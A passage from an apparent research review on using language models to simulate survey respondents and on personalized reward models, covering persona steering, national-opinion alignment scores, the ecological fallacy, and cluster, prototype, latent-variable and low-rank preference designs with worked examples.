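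However, examples like these show both how the group differs from other people and how people in general respond to questions of this type. If most people are reluctant to read most books, real answers from Republicans might also have improved the predictions for Democrats. Comparing these examples with ones from the general public would show how much of the improvement is specific to the group.

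Meister and colleagues also found that the earlier method, which used the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters, had made models look worse than they were. With that method, GPT-4's average total variation distance was 0.550, which is worse than the 0.363 for giving every option an equal share. When they instead asked GPT-4 to write out the percentages it expected for each answer, the distance was 0.229. Even with the better method, GPT-4 was only slightly better than people at guessing a group's opinions. Its distance was 0.204 on the two datasets that both attempted, against 0.250 for the human participants.

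Researchers can also use survey data to find out which facts about a person belong in a prompt. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions from four US and German surveys as each of the real respondents. Each prompt gave five facts about the respondent from the rest of the survey, which could be attitudes or behaviour as well as demographics.

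These descriptions worked better than no description, especially on contested questions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, a model's default answer was already close to the majority view. Facts that correlated with the target question in the survey data led to better predictions than facts the model had picked as relevant. But Fröhling and colleagues calculated these correlations from people's real answers to the question they were trying to predict. A researcher with a completely new question would have to rely on a similar one from an older survey.

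*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tested descriptions built from public records of people's behaviour in other domains. These rarely did better than basic demographic information, mainly because the people in those records differed from those in the survey. Descriptions built from answers to related survey questions generalised better to new questions, and improved as more answers became available.

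### Steering towards national opinions

For countries, the benefit of real answers varies more. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models on 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about politics, religion and ethics. The models wrote out the percentages they expected. The table gives alignment scores for two countries, with prompts in English:

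| Country | Model | No steering | Country named | Country named, plus real answers to five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | GPT-3.5 | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| China | GPT-4 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.863 |
| China | GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| China | Average of eight models | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.860 |
| Germany | GPT-3.5 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| Germany | GPT-4 | 0.847 | 0.874 | 0.867 |
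| Germany | GPT-5 | 0.883 | 0.913 | 0.898 |
| Germany | Average of eight models | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.858 |

For China, the label raised the average score by about 0.023, and the real answers added another 0.024. For Germany, the label raised the score by 0.020, and the real answers added nothing.

The country label helped newer OpenAI models more. Naming China raised the score by 0.003 for GPT-3.5, 0.010 for GPT-4 and 0.061 for GPT-5. Adding five real answers then helped GPT-5 very little, and slightly lowered its score for Germany. This is probably because GPT-5 had already learned much of what the examples could show. World Values Survey results have been public for years, so some of the label's effect may come from memorized results. If so, the effect would be smaller on questions that have not appeared in any survey.

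Changing the language of the prompt worked about as well as naming the country. With no other steering, prompts in Chinese raised the average score for China to 0.837, and prompts in German raised the score for Germany to 0.861. Combining the language, the country's name and real answers gave the best averages, 0.877 for China and 0.890 for Germany.

Liu and colleagues also compared the models' unsteered answers with the survey's average answers across all countries. For most countries, this average was closer to the country's own answers than the unsteered answers of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models in the study. Part of steering's effect is therefore to make a model match a country's answers as well as a simple average of survey results already does.

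A follow-up, *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), showed how these scores can mislead. It ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their people's answers matched the unsteered answers of one model, OLMo 3.1. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that gave fairly even percentages would match them whatever it had learned about Mongolia.

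The percentages a model writes down can also differ from how it answers. The researchers asked three models for a country's distribution of answers, and separately had them answer as a typical person from that country. On 37% of the questions, the model's answer was not the one it had given the highest percentage. A good score for written percentages therefore shows that a model can describe a group, but not that thousands of simulated respondents, each giving one answer, would resemble it.

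Liu and colleagues reduced this mismatch by taking a weighted average of the written percentages and the probabilities of the answer letters. Across six models and three datasets, the top answer in the combined distribution matched the model's own answer 96% of the time, up from 72%. However, the combined distribution matched real opinion somewhat less closely, with the total variation distance rising from 0.288 to 0.338.

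### Do steered models reproduce the links between opinions?

Matching the answers to each question separately is not enough for many uses of a survey, because opinions in real populations are related. For instance, groups that place more importance on family may also place more on respect for authority. A model could get the average answer to both questions roughly right in every group and still miss this link.

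In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for such links with ten groups from the World Values Survey: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, and people from four countries or regions. They steered a small model, Phi-3 Mini, with either a persona prompt or OpinionGPT, a version of the model with a separate add-on for each group. OpinionGPT's developers had trained each add-on using posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions.

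The researchers calculated each group's average answer to every question. For each pair of questions, they measured whether groups with a high average on one also tended to have a high average on the other. This gave one set of correlations for real people and one for each steering method. They then measured how well each method's set matched the set for real people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They repeated this for broad topics, such as religion or politics, by combining the questions on each.

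| Compared with the real correlations | Individual questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Real averages, shuffled among the groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One random half of the respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods captured only a little of the links between real opinions. Chance variation in the survey can't explain their low scores, because the last row shows that these links are very stable.

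Which method did better also depended on the measure. On single questions, OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompts to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompts often led the model to give nearly the same answer every time, which worsened their results on this measure. But they did better on the correlations. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained add-ons may have diverged from one another, while the persona prompts all used one shared model.

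These results come from one small model, and larger ones may do better. The correlations also describe differences between groups, not whether the same person holds both opinions. Still, the reversal means a researcher can't use scores on single questions to decide whether a steered model is suitable for studying how opinions relate to each other.

### Do persona effects carry over?

Researchers who have checked a persona prompt on one set of questions usually want to use it on others, and perhaps with a newer model. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied when this is safe. They measured a persona effect as the change in a model's preference between two answers when one attribute in the prompt changes, such as from low to high risk tolerance. They tested 57 attributes in seven models, each before and after the training that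 turns a raw language model into an assistant.

That training changed different persona effects in different ways. In OLMo 3, its first stage strengthened most of them but weakened the effect of gender. The researchers used 181 questions to estimate how much training had multiplied each attribute's effect, then used those estimates to predict the effects on 45 new questions.

In six of the seven models, separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question predicted the new effects better than a single multiplier did. But the improvements were small, at most about 3% of the total squared size of the effects, and were clearly distinguishable from chance in only two models.

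The multipliers from one model were of little use for another. Zhou and colleagues tried all 42 combinations of a source model and a target model, adjusting only the overall strength of the effects to fit the target. In 40 of them, the source model's multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier estimated on the target model. When the prompt was reworded, new estimates predicted better than the old ones in all six models tested, although changing only the examples in the prompt often did little harm. A persona prompt therefore needs to be checked again when the model or wording changes.

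None of this shows whether persona effects resemble differences between real people, so Zhou and colleagues also used OpinionQA to measure how often naming a group moved a model's answers in the right direction. For example, if older people support a policy more than younger people do, a model's answers should show more support when the prompt describes an older person. The models got the direction right 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

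The researchers then used real survey answers to correct the models' confidence. They fitted one number per model, called a temperature, which makes all its answer distributions more even or more concentrated. This removed most of the error from overconfident answers, and fitting it with real answers to 32 questions worked almost as well as using 84. But the same temperature applies to every group, so it can't change which group a model places higher on a question or correct a label that moves the answers in the wrong direction.

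## Why do demographic labels help more on opinion surveys than on chatbot responses?

Naming a group in a prompt usually moves a model's survey answers towards that group's. Yet a person's demographic attributes barely help a model predict how that person will judge a text. Three explanations are plausible, and each makes a prediction that researchers can test:

- Researchers score the two tasks differently. If this explains the contrast, labels should look weak on surveys too once researchers check each person's answer.
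- Surveys ask about subjects that divide demographic groups, and most chatbot requests don't. If so, labels should predict political answers better than other answers from the same people.
- The responses people choose between are too alike to reveal differences in values. If so, labels should become more useful when the responses differ more.

There is good evidence that the scoring and the subject both affect how much demographic labels help. Researchers have also shown that chatbot responses are often too alike, but they have not shown that more varied responses would make demographic labels more useful.

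### Matching a group without predicting its members

Consider again two groups of 100 people, one in which 60 prefer response A and one in which 40 do. A model that doesn't know which group it is dealing with can do no better than estimate 50% for both. The table compares three things a model could do for the group in which 60 people prefer A:

| What the model does | Alignment score | Correct guesses about members |
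|---|---|---|
| Ignores the label and picks A half the time | 0.9 | 50% |
| Uses the label and picks A 60% of the time | 1.0 | 52% |
| Uses the label and always picks A | 0.6 | 60% |

If 60% of a group chooses A over B, a model that picks A 60% of the time matches the group perfectly. Its guess about a member is right when both the guess and the member's choice are A or both are B, which happens 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Using the demographic label therefore removes all the error in describing the group, but improves guesses about individuals by only two percentage points over a coin flip.

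Always picking A produces better guesses, but it describes a group in which nobody disagrees, so its alignment score is lower than that of a model with no label. A method can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The ecological fallacy is treating a pattern among groups as if it held among individuals. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic demonstration. In the 1930 US census, 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. Across individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy had a small positive correlation of 0.118. Across the 48 states, the correlation was −0.526, meaning that states with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy. This could happen if immigrants mostly settled in states where other people were unusually literate. Someone who had only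 the state figures might wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than everyone else.

The state figures give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people, but not how many people were both. Correlations also tend to be stronger across groups than across individuals. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine large regions.

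### Do detailed profiles predict individual survey answers?

If scoring explains part of the contrast, survey predictions should look much less impressive when researchers check them person by person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models to stand in for human participants. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported whether the model did better than predicting the average answer for everyone.

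This comparison matters because a prediction can be close to a person's answer without reflecting anything about that person. Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ines answers 70. A model that predicts 62 for her is off by 8 points, but predicting the average for everybody would have been off by only 10 points for her.

Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions. For Ines, this leaves a real deviation of +10 and a predicted deviation of +2. They then squared the correlation between the real and predicted deviations to get the share of variance explained. They applied this to predictions from four public datasets, using the models that earlier researchers had built:

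| Dataset | Content | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 18 studies with the same pool of participants | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | Survey questions and experiments | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | Political attitudes | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

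Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 100, but its definition varies between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

In every dataset, the average answer was more accurate than the model's individual predictions. The average came from other participants' real answers to the same question, which a researcher asking a new question would not have. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a model can score about 75 while hardly telling people apart.

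The profiles did help the models predict individuals' answers in the Megastudy. GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance with no profile, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to different participants, the 4.44% fell to at most 0.04%. The figure for demographics is close to the one in Hu and Collier's data, where annotators' demographics explain 2.5% of the disagreement over the politeness of emails. Much of the apparent advantage of surveys therefore disappears when researchers score predictions for individuals.

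Part of the unexplained variance is noise, which no profile could predict. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations persisted. A general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people accounted for only 6 of these 61 percentage points. The other 55 were specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. A person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of this lasting, question-specific part, while the model captured about 10%.

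The models used only part of the information in the profiles. In the Megastudy, a simple regression trained on other participants' answers explained 9.0% of the variance, about twice as much as GPT-4.1 did from the same records.

Fine-tuning a model on human answers can also make the spread of its predictions more realistic while making it worse at predicting individuals. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's predictions for a question typically had 63% of the spread of the real answers. Fine-tuning raised this to 93%, so the simulated participants disagreed almost as much as real ones, but the model was often wrong about which people disagreed. The share of variance explained by the question-specific part of its predictions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. The model's average answers also became less accurate, and their mean distance from the real averages rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

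### Political questions and everyday requests

Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because profiles predict answers to some questions much better than others even when researchers score both the same way. In Twin-2K-500, the question-specific part of the model's predictions explained 13.4% of the variance between people on ten questions about support for particular policies, but 0.4% on 29 questions outside the policy task. People's answers were about equally stable in both sets, so noise can't account for the difference. The profiles included personality and economic preferences as well as demographics. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the profiles lacked information relevant to the other questions or the model failed to use it.

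Hu and Collier suggest that Americans' votes are so predictable partly because politics has become more polarised and people increasingly vote like others in their group. Party is also a strong predictor of answers in OpinionQA. Judging whether a comment is offensive leaves more room for personal interpretation. Hu and Collier tested whether models could use informative profiles by giving them survey questions that people's characteristics predicted to different degrees. The models were more accurate on questions where those characteristics predicted the answers better. One model with 70 billion parameters captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. This suggests that weak results elsewhere often come from uninformative profiles rather than from a model's inability to use them.

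#### Country and demographics in Europe

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares how much different labels explain. It uses the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The researchers put the same questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, asking each question 20 times and taking the most common answer. They then scored how close each person's answers were to a model's, from 0 to 1, averaged over 45 questions.

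The researchers tried to predict these scores from a person's country, from 15 other characteristics, or from both. The characteristics included gender, education, income, occupation, religion and time spent online. The variance explained, measured on people outside the training data, depended on the model:

- Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8%. For eight of the ten models, the figure was between 15% and 22%.
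- The 15 characteristics together explained about as much as country alone, or less.
- Country and the characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%.

The differences between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of the other characteristics, so country was not simply a stand-in for those characteristics. The gap in agreement with the models was 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria, the countries that agreed most and least, compared with 0.01 between men and women.

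How much country explained depended heavily on the questions. The full set covered issues such as gay rights, gender equality and climate change, where political debate varies by country. A subset of 21 questions asked about personal values in the abstract, such as whether the respondent is like someone who wants to be rich or looks for adventures. On this subset, country explained much less for six of the ten models, and less relative to the other characteristics. We would expect this if labels work best on issues that already divide societies.

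These percentages are much higher than those for individual ratings of texts, but the two are not comparable, because averaging over many questions removes most of the variation that is specific to one question. Suppose a person's agreement with a model on a single question has a variance of 1, with 0.01 coming from the person's country, 0.04 from other traits that affect every question alike, and 0.95 from reactions to that particular question. Country then explains 1% of the variance. If the reactions to different questions are unrelated, averaging over 45 questions shrinks their contribution from 0.95 to 0.021 and leaves the rest unchanged. Country now explains 0.01 out of 0.071, or 14%. A label can therefore predict a person's average agreement with a model fairly well but help little in predicting any one answer.

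#### What decides a choice between two responses?

Most chatbot requests are not about gay rights or climate change, and even when they are, people may judge a response on its style. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants, comparing responses to the same prompt so that differences in topic could not affect the results. Although the models had been instructed to keep their responses short, length, formatting and refusals were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures of the qualities PRISM had asked about in its survey, such as factuality and creativity.

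Some of these tastes were personal. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback also gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the feedback came from earlier conversations. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate such tastes well. Information about the person improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved them by 1.11. A demographic label would help here only if it predicted something like a taste for brevity, and we have less reason to expect age or religion to predict that than to predict views on abortion.

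People may also have no firm preference between two similar responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study, collected choices between responses that drew on stored information about the user. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 74% of the time if their first preference had been strong, and 59% if it had been slight. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but such changes of mind limit how accurately any model can predict people's choices, with or without demographic labels.

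### Can similar responses hide differences in values?

People with very different values can't show that difference if all the responses express the same values. Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One would like a reply that draws on religious faith, and the other would prefer a secular one. If all four responses are secular, both people must choose on some other basis, such as length or tone. A reward model trained on their choices can't learn that they disagree about religion, whatever demographic labels it is given.

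To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared the responses that models usually give with the preferences of the 15,000 people in their five-country survey. They used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, jokes or help with writing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, generated several responses to each prompt, and the researchers selected three that differed in values, two on opposite sides and one balanced. For each of 20 prompts, participants chose one of four responses, these three and Llama's ordinary one, in a language of their country.

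About 70% of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and tolerance. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged each person's scores.

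They then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more traditional or more secular-rational than the balanced response, or more concerned with survival or with self-expression. In English, almost all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the people scored at least as high as the models' lowest score on both dimensions.

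This figure describes the range of values the models covered and does not mean that the other 59% of people disliked the models' responses. Participants chose Llama's ordinary response in 35% of cases in India and up to 61% in the United States, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of their main analysis because the ordinary response usually leaned the same way as one of the other three and would have unbalanced the options.

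Leaving out choices of the ordinary response also means that each person's score depends on very few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, roughly seven each. If a participant chose the ordinary response half the time, only three or four choices per dimension remained. If everyone had picked at random among the other three responses, with three choices each, 30% of people would have averaged below 0.2 or above 0.8. Some of the wide variation within countries may therefore be due to chance rather than lasting differences between people.

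The similarity between countries is more certain, because chance differences largely average out across 3,000 people per country. This similarity also helps to distinguish between the explanations. Scoring groups instead of individuals would not make the country label much more useful here, because a single distribution would fit all five countries about equally well. The countries also looked similar when the responses offered had clearly different values.

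A better explanation is that the questions cover different subjects. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions distinguish countries in the World Values Survey, which includes questions about God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike in their study because the prompts were everyday and non-political. They have not tested this by repeating the survey with political prompts, and the comparison covers countries, not age, gender or religion.

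### Training on deliberately different responses

Developers usually collect several responses by running a model repeatedly on the same prompt. Each run is independent, so the model tends to produce its usual kind of answer every time. Only 15% of four-response sets collected this way included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Making word choice more random did not reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

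Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four responses at once, with the instruction to "represent diverse values". The model can then make each response different from those it has already written. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction did not name traditional or survival values, the method raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60% and the share with a survival response to 53%.

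The researchers then tested what training could learn from the two kinds of response. They used the prompts from PRISM and had a judge based on GPT-4o choose the response that best expressed a target value. They trained models on these choices and measured how often the trained model's answers expressed the value more strongly than the original model's did. A result of 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation:

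| Target value | Independent responses from one model | PRISM's original responses from 21 models | Deliberately different responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Responses from 21 models were often little better than responses from one, because the models had similar leanings. Across two Llama models, four training methods and four values, responses deliberately made to differ gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt.

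The experiment shows that similar responses can prevent a model from learning a preference that exists. But every choice came from a judge that consistently favoured one value, while real people also care about length and accuracy and may not choose consistently. The same judge graded the trained models, so any mistakes it made, for example about what counts as traditional, would affect both the training and the results.

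The experiment did not involve demographic labels either. To find out whether labels help so little because the responses are similar, researchers would need to have the same people choose among ordinary responses and among deliberately varied ones to the same prompts. They could then check whether adding a label improves held-out accuracy more for the varied responses. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset supplies the varied half of this comparison. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, most of them between deliberately varied responses, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. More varied responses may not be enough, however, since a later search of this dataset found no signal of individual preferences.

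## How are individual preference types learned from choices?

A developer can learn a person's preferences from their past choices instead of their demographic attributes, but most people have made very few choices. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used half of each PRISM participant's conversations for learning and half for testing, which left fewer than four choices per person on average to learn from. They built on a reward model that describes each response with 4,096 numbers, and four choices are too few to show how much each number matters to one person.

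This is why researchers learn shared patterns from everyone's choices and estimate only each person's place among them.

### Inferring one person's type

Suppose there are only two preference types, and we already know how people of each type choose. When offered a concise response and a long one, people of type 1 pick the concise one 80% of the time, and people of type 2 pick it 30% of the time. Half the population belongs to each type. All numbers in this example are invented.

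Paul picks the concise response in three of four choices. Someone of type 1 would do this with a probability of 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.41, and someone of type 2 with a probability of 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.076. Bayes' rule weights each figure by how common the type is:

P(type 1 given the choices) = (0.5 × 0.41) / (0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.076) = 0.84

Suppose the developer also knows Paul's demographic group, and 60% of that group is type 1. Replacing the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with 0.6 and 0.4 raises the result to 0.89.

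| What the developer knows | Probability that Paul is type 1 | Probability that he picks the concise response next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| His group | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| His four choices | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| His group and his four choices | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The label acts as a prior, a starting estimate that a few choices easily outweigh. Even without a label, one choice of a concise response would raise the probability that Paul is type 1 from 0.50 to 0.73.

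If Paul belonged to a group in which only 40% were type 1, the same four choices would give a probability of 0.78. The choices shrink the gap between members of the two groups from 20 percentage points to 11. Four more choices with the same split would shrink it to less than 3. This assumes that the group label carries no information about Paul's taste beyond his type.

### Four ways to learn the types

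Nobody knows the types in advance, so a model has to learn them from the same choices it uses to place people among them. The four main designs all use the Bradley–Terry formula but replace the pooled score with a score r_u(x,y) for each user u.

| Design | What represents a person | What people share | How the model places a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Membership of one cluster | A reward function for each cluster | It finds the cluster that best fits the user's choices |
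| Prototypes | Weights on a few ideal points | The ideal points and a way of comparing responses | It fits the weights |
| Latent variable | A distribution over user vectors | An encoder and a reward model | It runs the encoder once |
| Low-rank factors | Weights on a few scoring patterns | The scoring patterns | It fits the weights |

#### Clusters

The simplest design puts each person in one of K clusters and gives every cluster its own reward function:

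r_u(x,y) = r_c(x,y), where c is the cluster of user u

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, look for the K functions that maximise

the sum over users of (the highest log-probability that any of the K functions gives to that user's choices)

A program can do this by alternating between two tasks:

1. It starts with K different reward functions.
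2. It assigns each user to the function that gives their choices the highest probability.
3. It refits each function to the choices of the users assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Neither task can make the fit worse, but the final clusters may depend on the functions the program started with.

A softer version, called expectation–maximisation, divides each user among the clusters according to how likely the user is to belong to each. In the example above, Paul's choices would count 84% towards fitting the function for type 1 and 16% towards the one for type 2. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to learn a mixture of reward functions and illustrates the need for it with film reviews. Most users wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted concise text and didn't care how positive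 it was. A language model trained with a single reward function wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

To place a new user, the program runs only step 2. It compares how well the existing functions explain the user's choices, without changing the functions.

#### Prototypes

Clusters force everyone into one type or another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, instead give each person an ideal point, which is a blend of K shared prototypes. Responses score higher the closer they are to it:

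r_u(x,y) = −‖f(x,y) − f(a_u)‖²

a_u = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p₁ to p_K are the prototypes, and w₁ to w_K are the user's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The function f is a neural network that places responses in a space where distance reflects how different they seem to people. The double bars stand for distance.

Suppose only length matters, and the two prototypes are a response of 50 words and one of 350 words. If Paul's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, his ideal response has 80 words. If Ines's are 0.1 and 0.9, hers has 320. Someone with equal weights would want 200 words and prefer a medium-length response to either extreme.

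Training starts with random prototypes and weights. For each batch of choices, the program computes every user's ideal point, scores both responses, and adjusts f, the prototypes and the weights to make the recorded choices more probable. Everyone's choices affect f and the prototypes, but a person's weights depend mainly on their own choices.

For a new user, the program keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the K weights. Before the user has made any choices, the program can use the average of the existing users' weights.

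In a second version, PAL-B, the ideal depends on the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice.

#### A latent variable

PAL has to fit weights for each new user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training a second network, an encoder, to read a few of a person's choices and estimate their taste:

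z ~ q(z given u's choices)

r_u(x,y) = r(x,y,z)

The user vector z is a list of numbers that describes the person's preferences. It is called a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. The encoder returns a bell-shaped distribution q over possible values of z, rather than a single value. The centre of q is the best estimate, and its width shows how uncertain that estimate is.

During training, the encoder reads several choices by one person, and the program draws a z from the resulting distribution. The reward model then uses z to predict another of that person's choices. The program adjusts both networks to maximise

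average log P(choice given z) − KL(q, prior)

The first term is higher when the predictions are better. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's distribution is from a prior shared by everyone. The encoder therefore learns to treat someone as unusual only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Poddar and colleagues found that, with many users, it was essential to pair each choice with several different selections of the same person's other choices.

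A new user answers a few survey questions, between two and eight in the experiments on language models, and the encoder produces the user's distribution without further training. To test the effect of mistakes, Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the answers. The method still predicted better than a pooled model when 25% were reversed, but only about as well when 50% were reversed, because the answers then carried no information. However, these users were simulated, and each judged responses by a fixed criterion such as helpfulness or honesty, which made them more consistent than real people.

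With very few choices per person, the encoder can also fail in training. It may avoid the penalty by returning nearly the same distribution for everyone while the reward model learns to ignore z, which effectively produces a pooled model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem, known as posterior collapse, to inferring each user in isolation. A later paper, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes the user vector affect the score more when a person's choices give a clear signal and less when they don't.

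#### Low-rank factors

The last design builds each person's score by adding up a few shared scores in different proportions:

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x,y) is the response's embedding, a list of numbers that the shared table V turns into K basis scores, and w_u contains the user's weight for each score. The name comes from linear algebra. The formula assumes that K patterns are enough to produce the enormous table of every user's score for every response, which means the table has low rank.

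Suppose one basis score measures detail and the other directness. The two answers about the necklace might then score as follows:

| Response | Detail | Directness | Ines's score (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Paul's score (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Short | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Ines scores the long response 2 points higher, so the model gives her an 88% chance of choosing it. Paul scores the short one 1 point higher, so the model gives him a 73% chance of choosing that one. In a real model, the basis scores are whatever patterns help predict the choices, and nobody names them.

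LoRe fits V and the users' weights together by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. It first averages the loss over each user's choices, so that users who made many choices don't dominate. As in PAL, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) allow weights of any size or sign in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They found training unstable because V and the weights are multiplied together, and it can easily get stuck on a poor combination of the two. To address this, they first build a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and a 1 or 0 for each recorded choice. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the few patterns that best reproduce this table. Training starts from those patterns and penalizes large weights.

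Placing a new user is much easier. With V fixed, finding the user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression, which has no poor solutions to get stuck on. With five basis scores, the program estimates five numbers instead of 4,096. Shenfeld and colleagues do this with 10 to 20 questions, each time choosing the pair of responses for which the user's preference is still most uncertain.

These designs overlap. A low-rank model becomes a cluster model if each person must have a weight of 1 on one basis score and 0 on the rest. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of the low-rank formula. Lee and colleagues combine low-rank factors with an encoder, which estimates a new user's weights in one pass.

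### Why are types hard to identify?

Four choices are often too few to identify someone's type, even when the types are known. In the example with two types, the best guess is type 1 for anyone who picks the concise response at least three times out of four, and type 2 for everyone else. This rule misclassifies 18% of type 1 people and 8% of type 2 people, or 13% overall. With 20 choices, the error would fall below 1%. Fitting a real model is harder, because the types also have to be learned from records as short as those in the four-choice example.

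#### Noise that looks like taste

Some apparent preferences are due to chance. If people chose between concise and long responses by tossing a coin, one in eight would pick the same kind four times in a row. A model could easily mistake them for people with very strong preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss makes this worse. If someone has always chosen concise responses, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores for concise and long responses widens, so the best-fitting gap is infinite unless something limits it. This is one reason to use a prior, bounded weights or a penalty on large weights.

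The same problem affects comparisons between people. Poddar and colleagues found that scores for different user vectors could have very different scales, which makes it difficult to train one system to serve everyone. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others, which always lies between 0 and 1.

People can also seem alike by chance. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) learned a vector of eight numbers for each of 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The most similar pair they highlight had a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This is weak evidence of a shared type, because 21 people form 210 pairs, and about one pair would be at least this similar if all the vectors pointed in random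 directions. When they sorted the people into two groups using vectors of 16 numbers, separate reward models for the groups barely improved on a single model trained on everyone's choices.

A model can at least keep track of how uncertain it is. In Lee and colleagues' method, each choice i produces its own estimate of the person's taste, with a variance that shows how uncertain it is. The variance of the combined estimate is

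1 / (1/variance₁ + 1/variance₂ + …)

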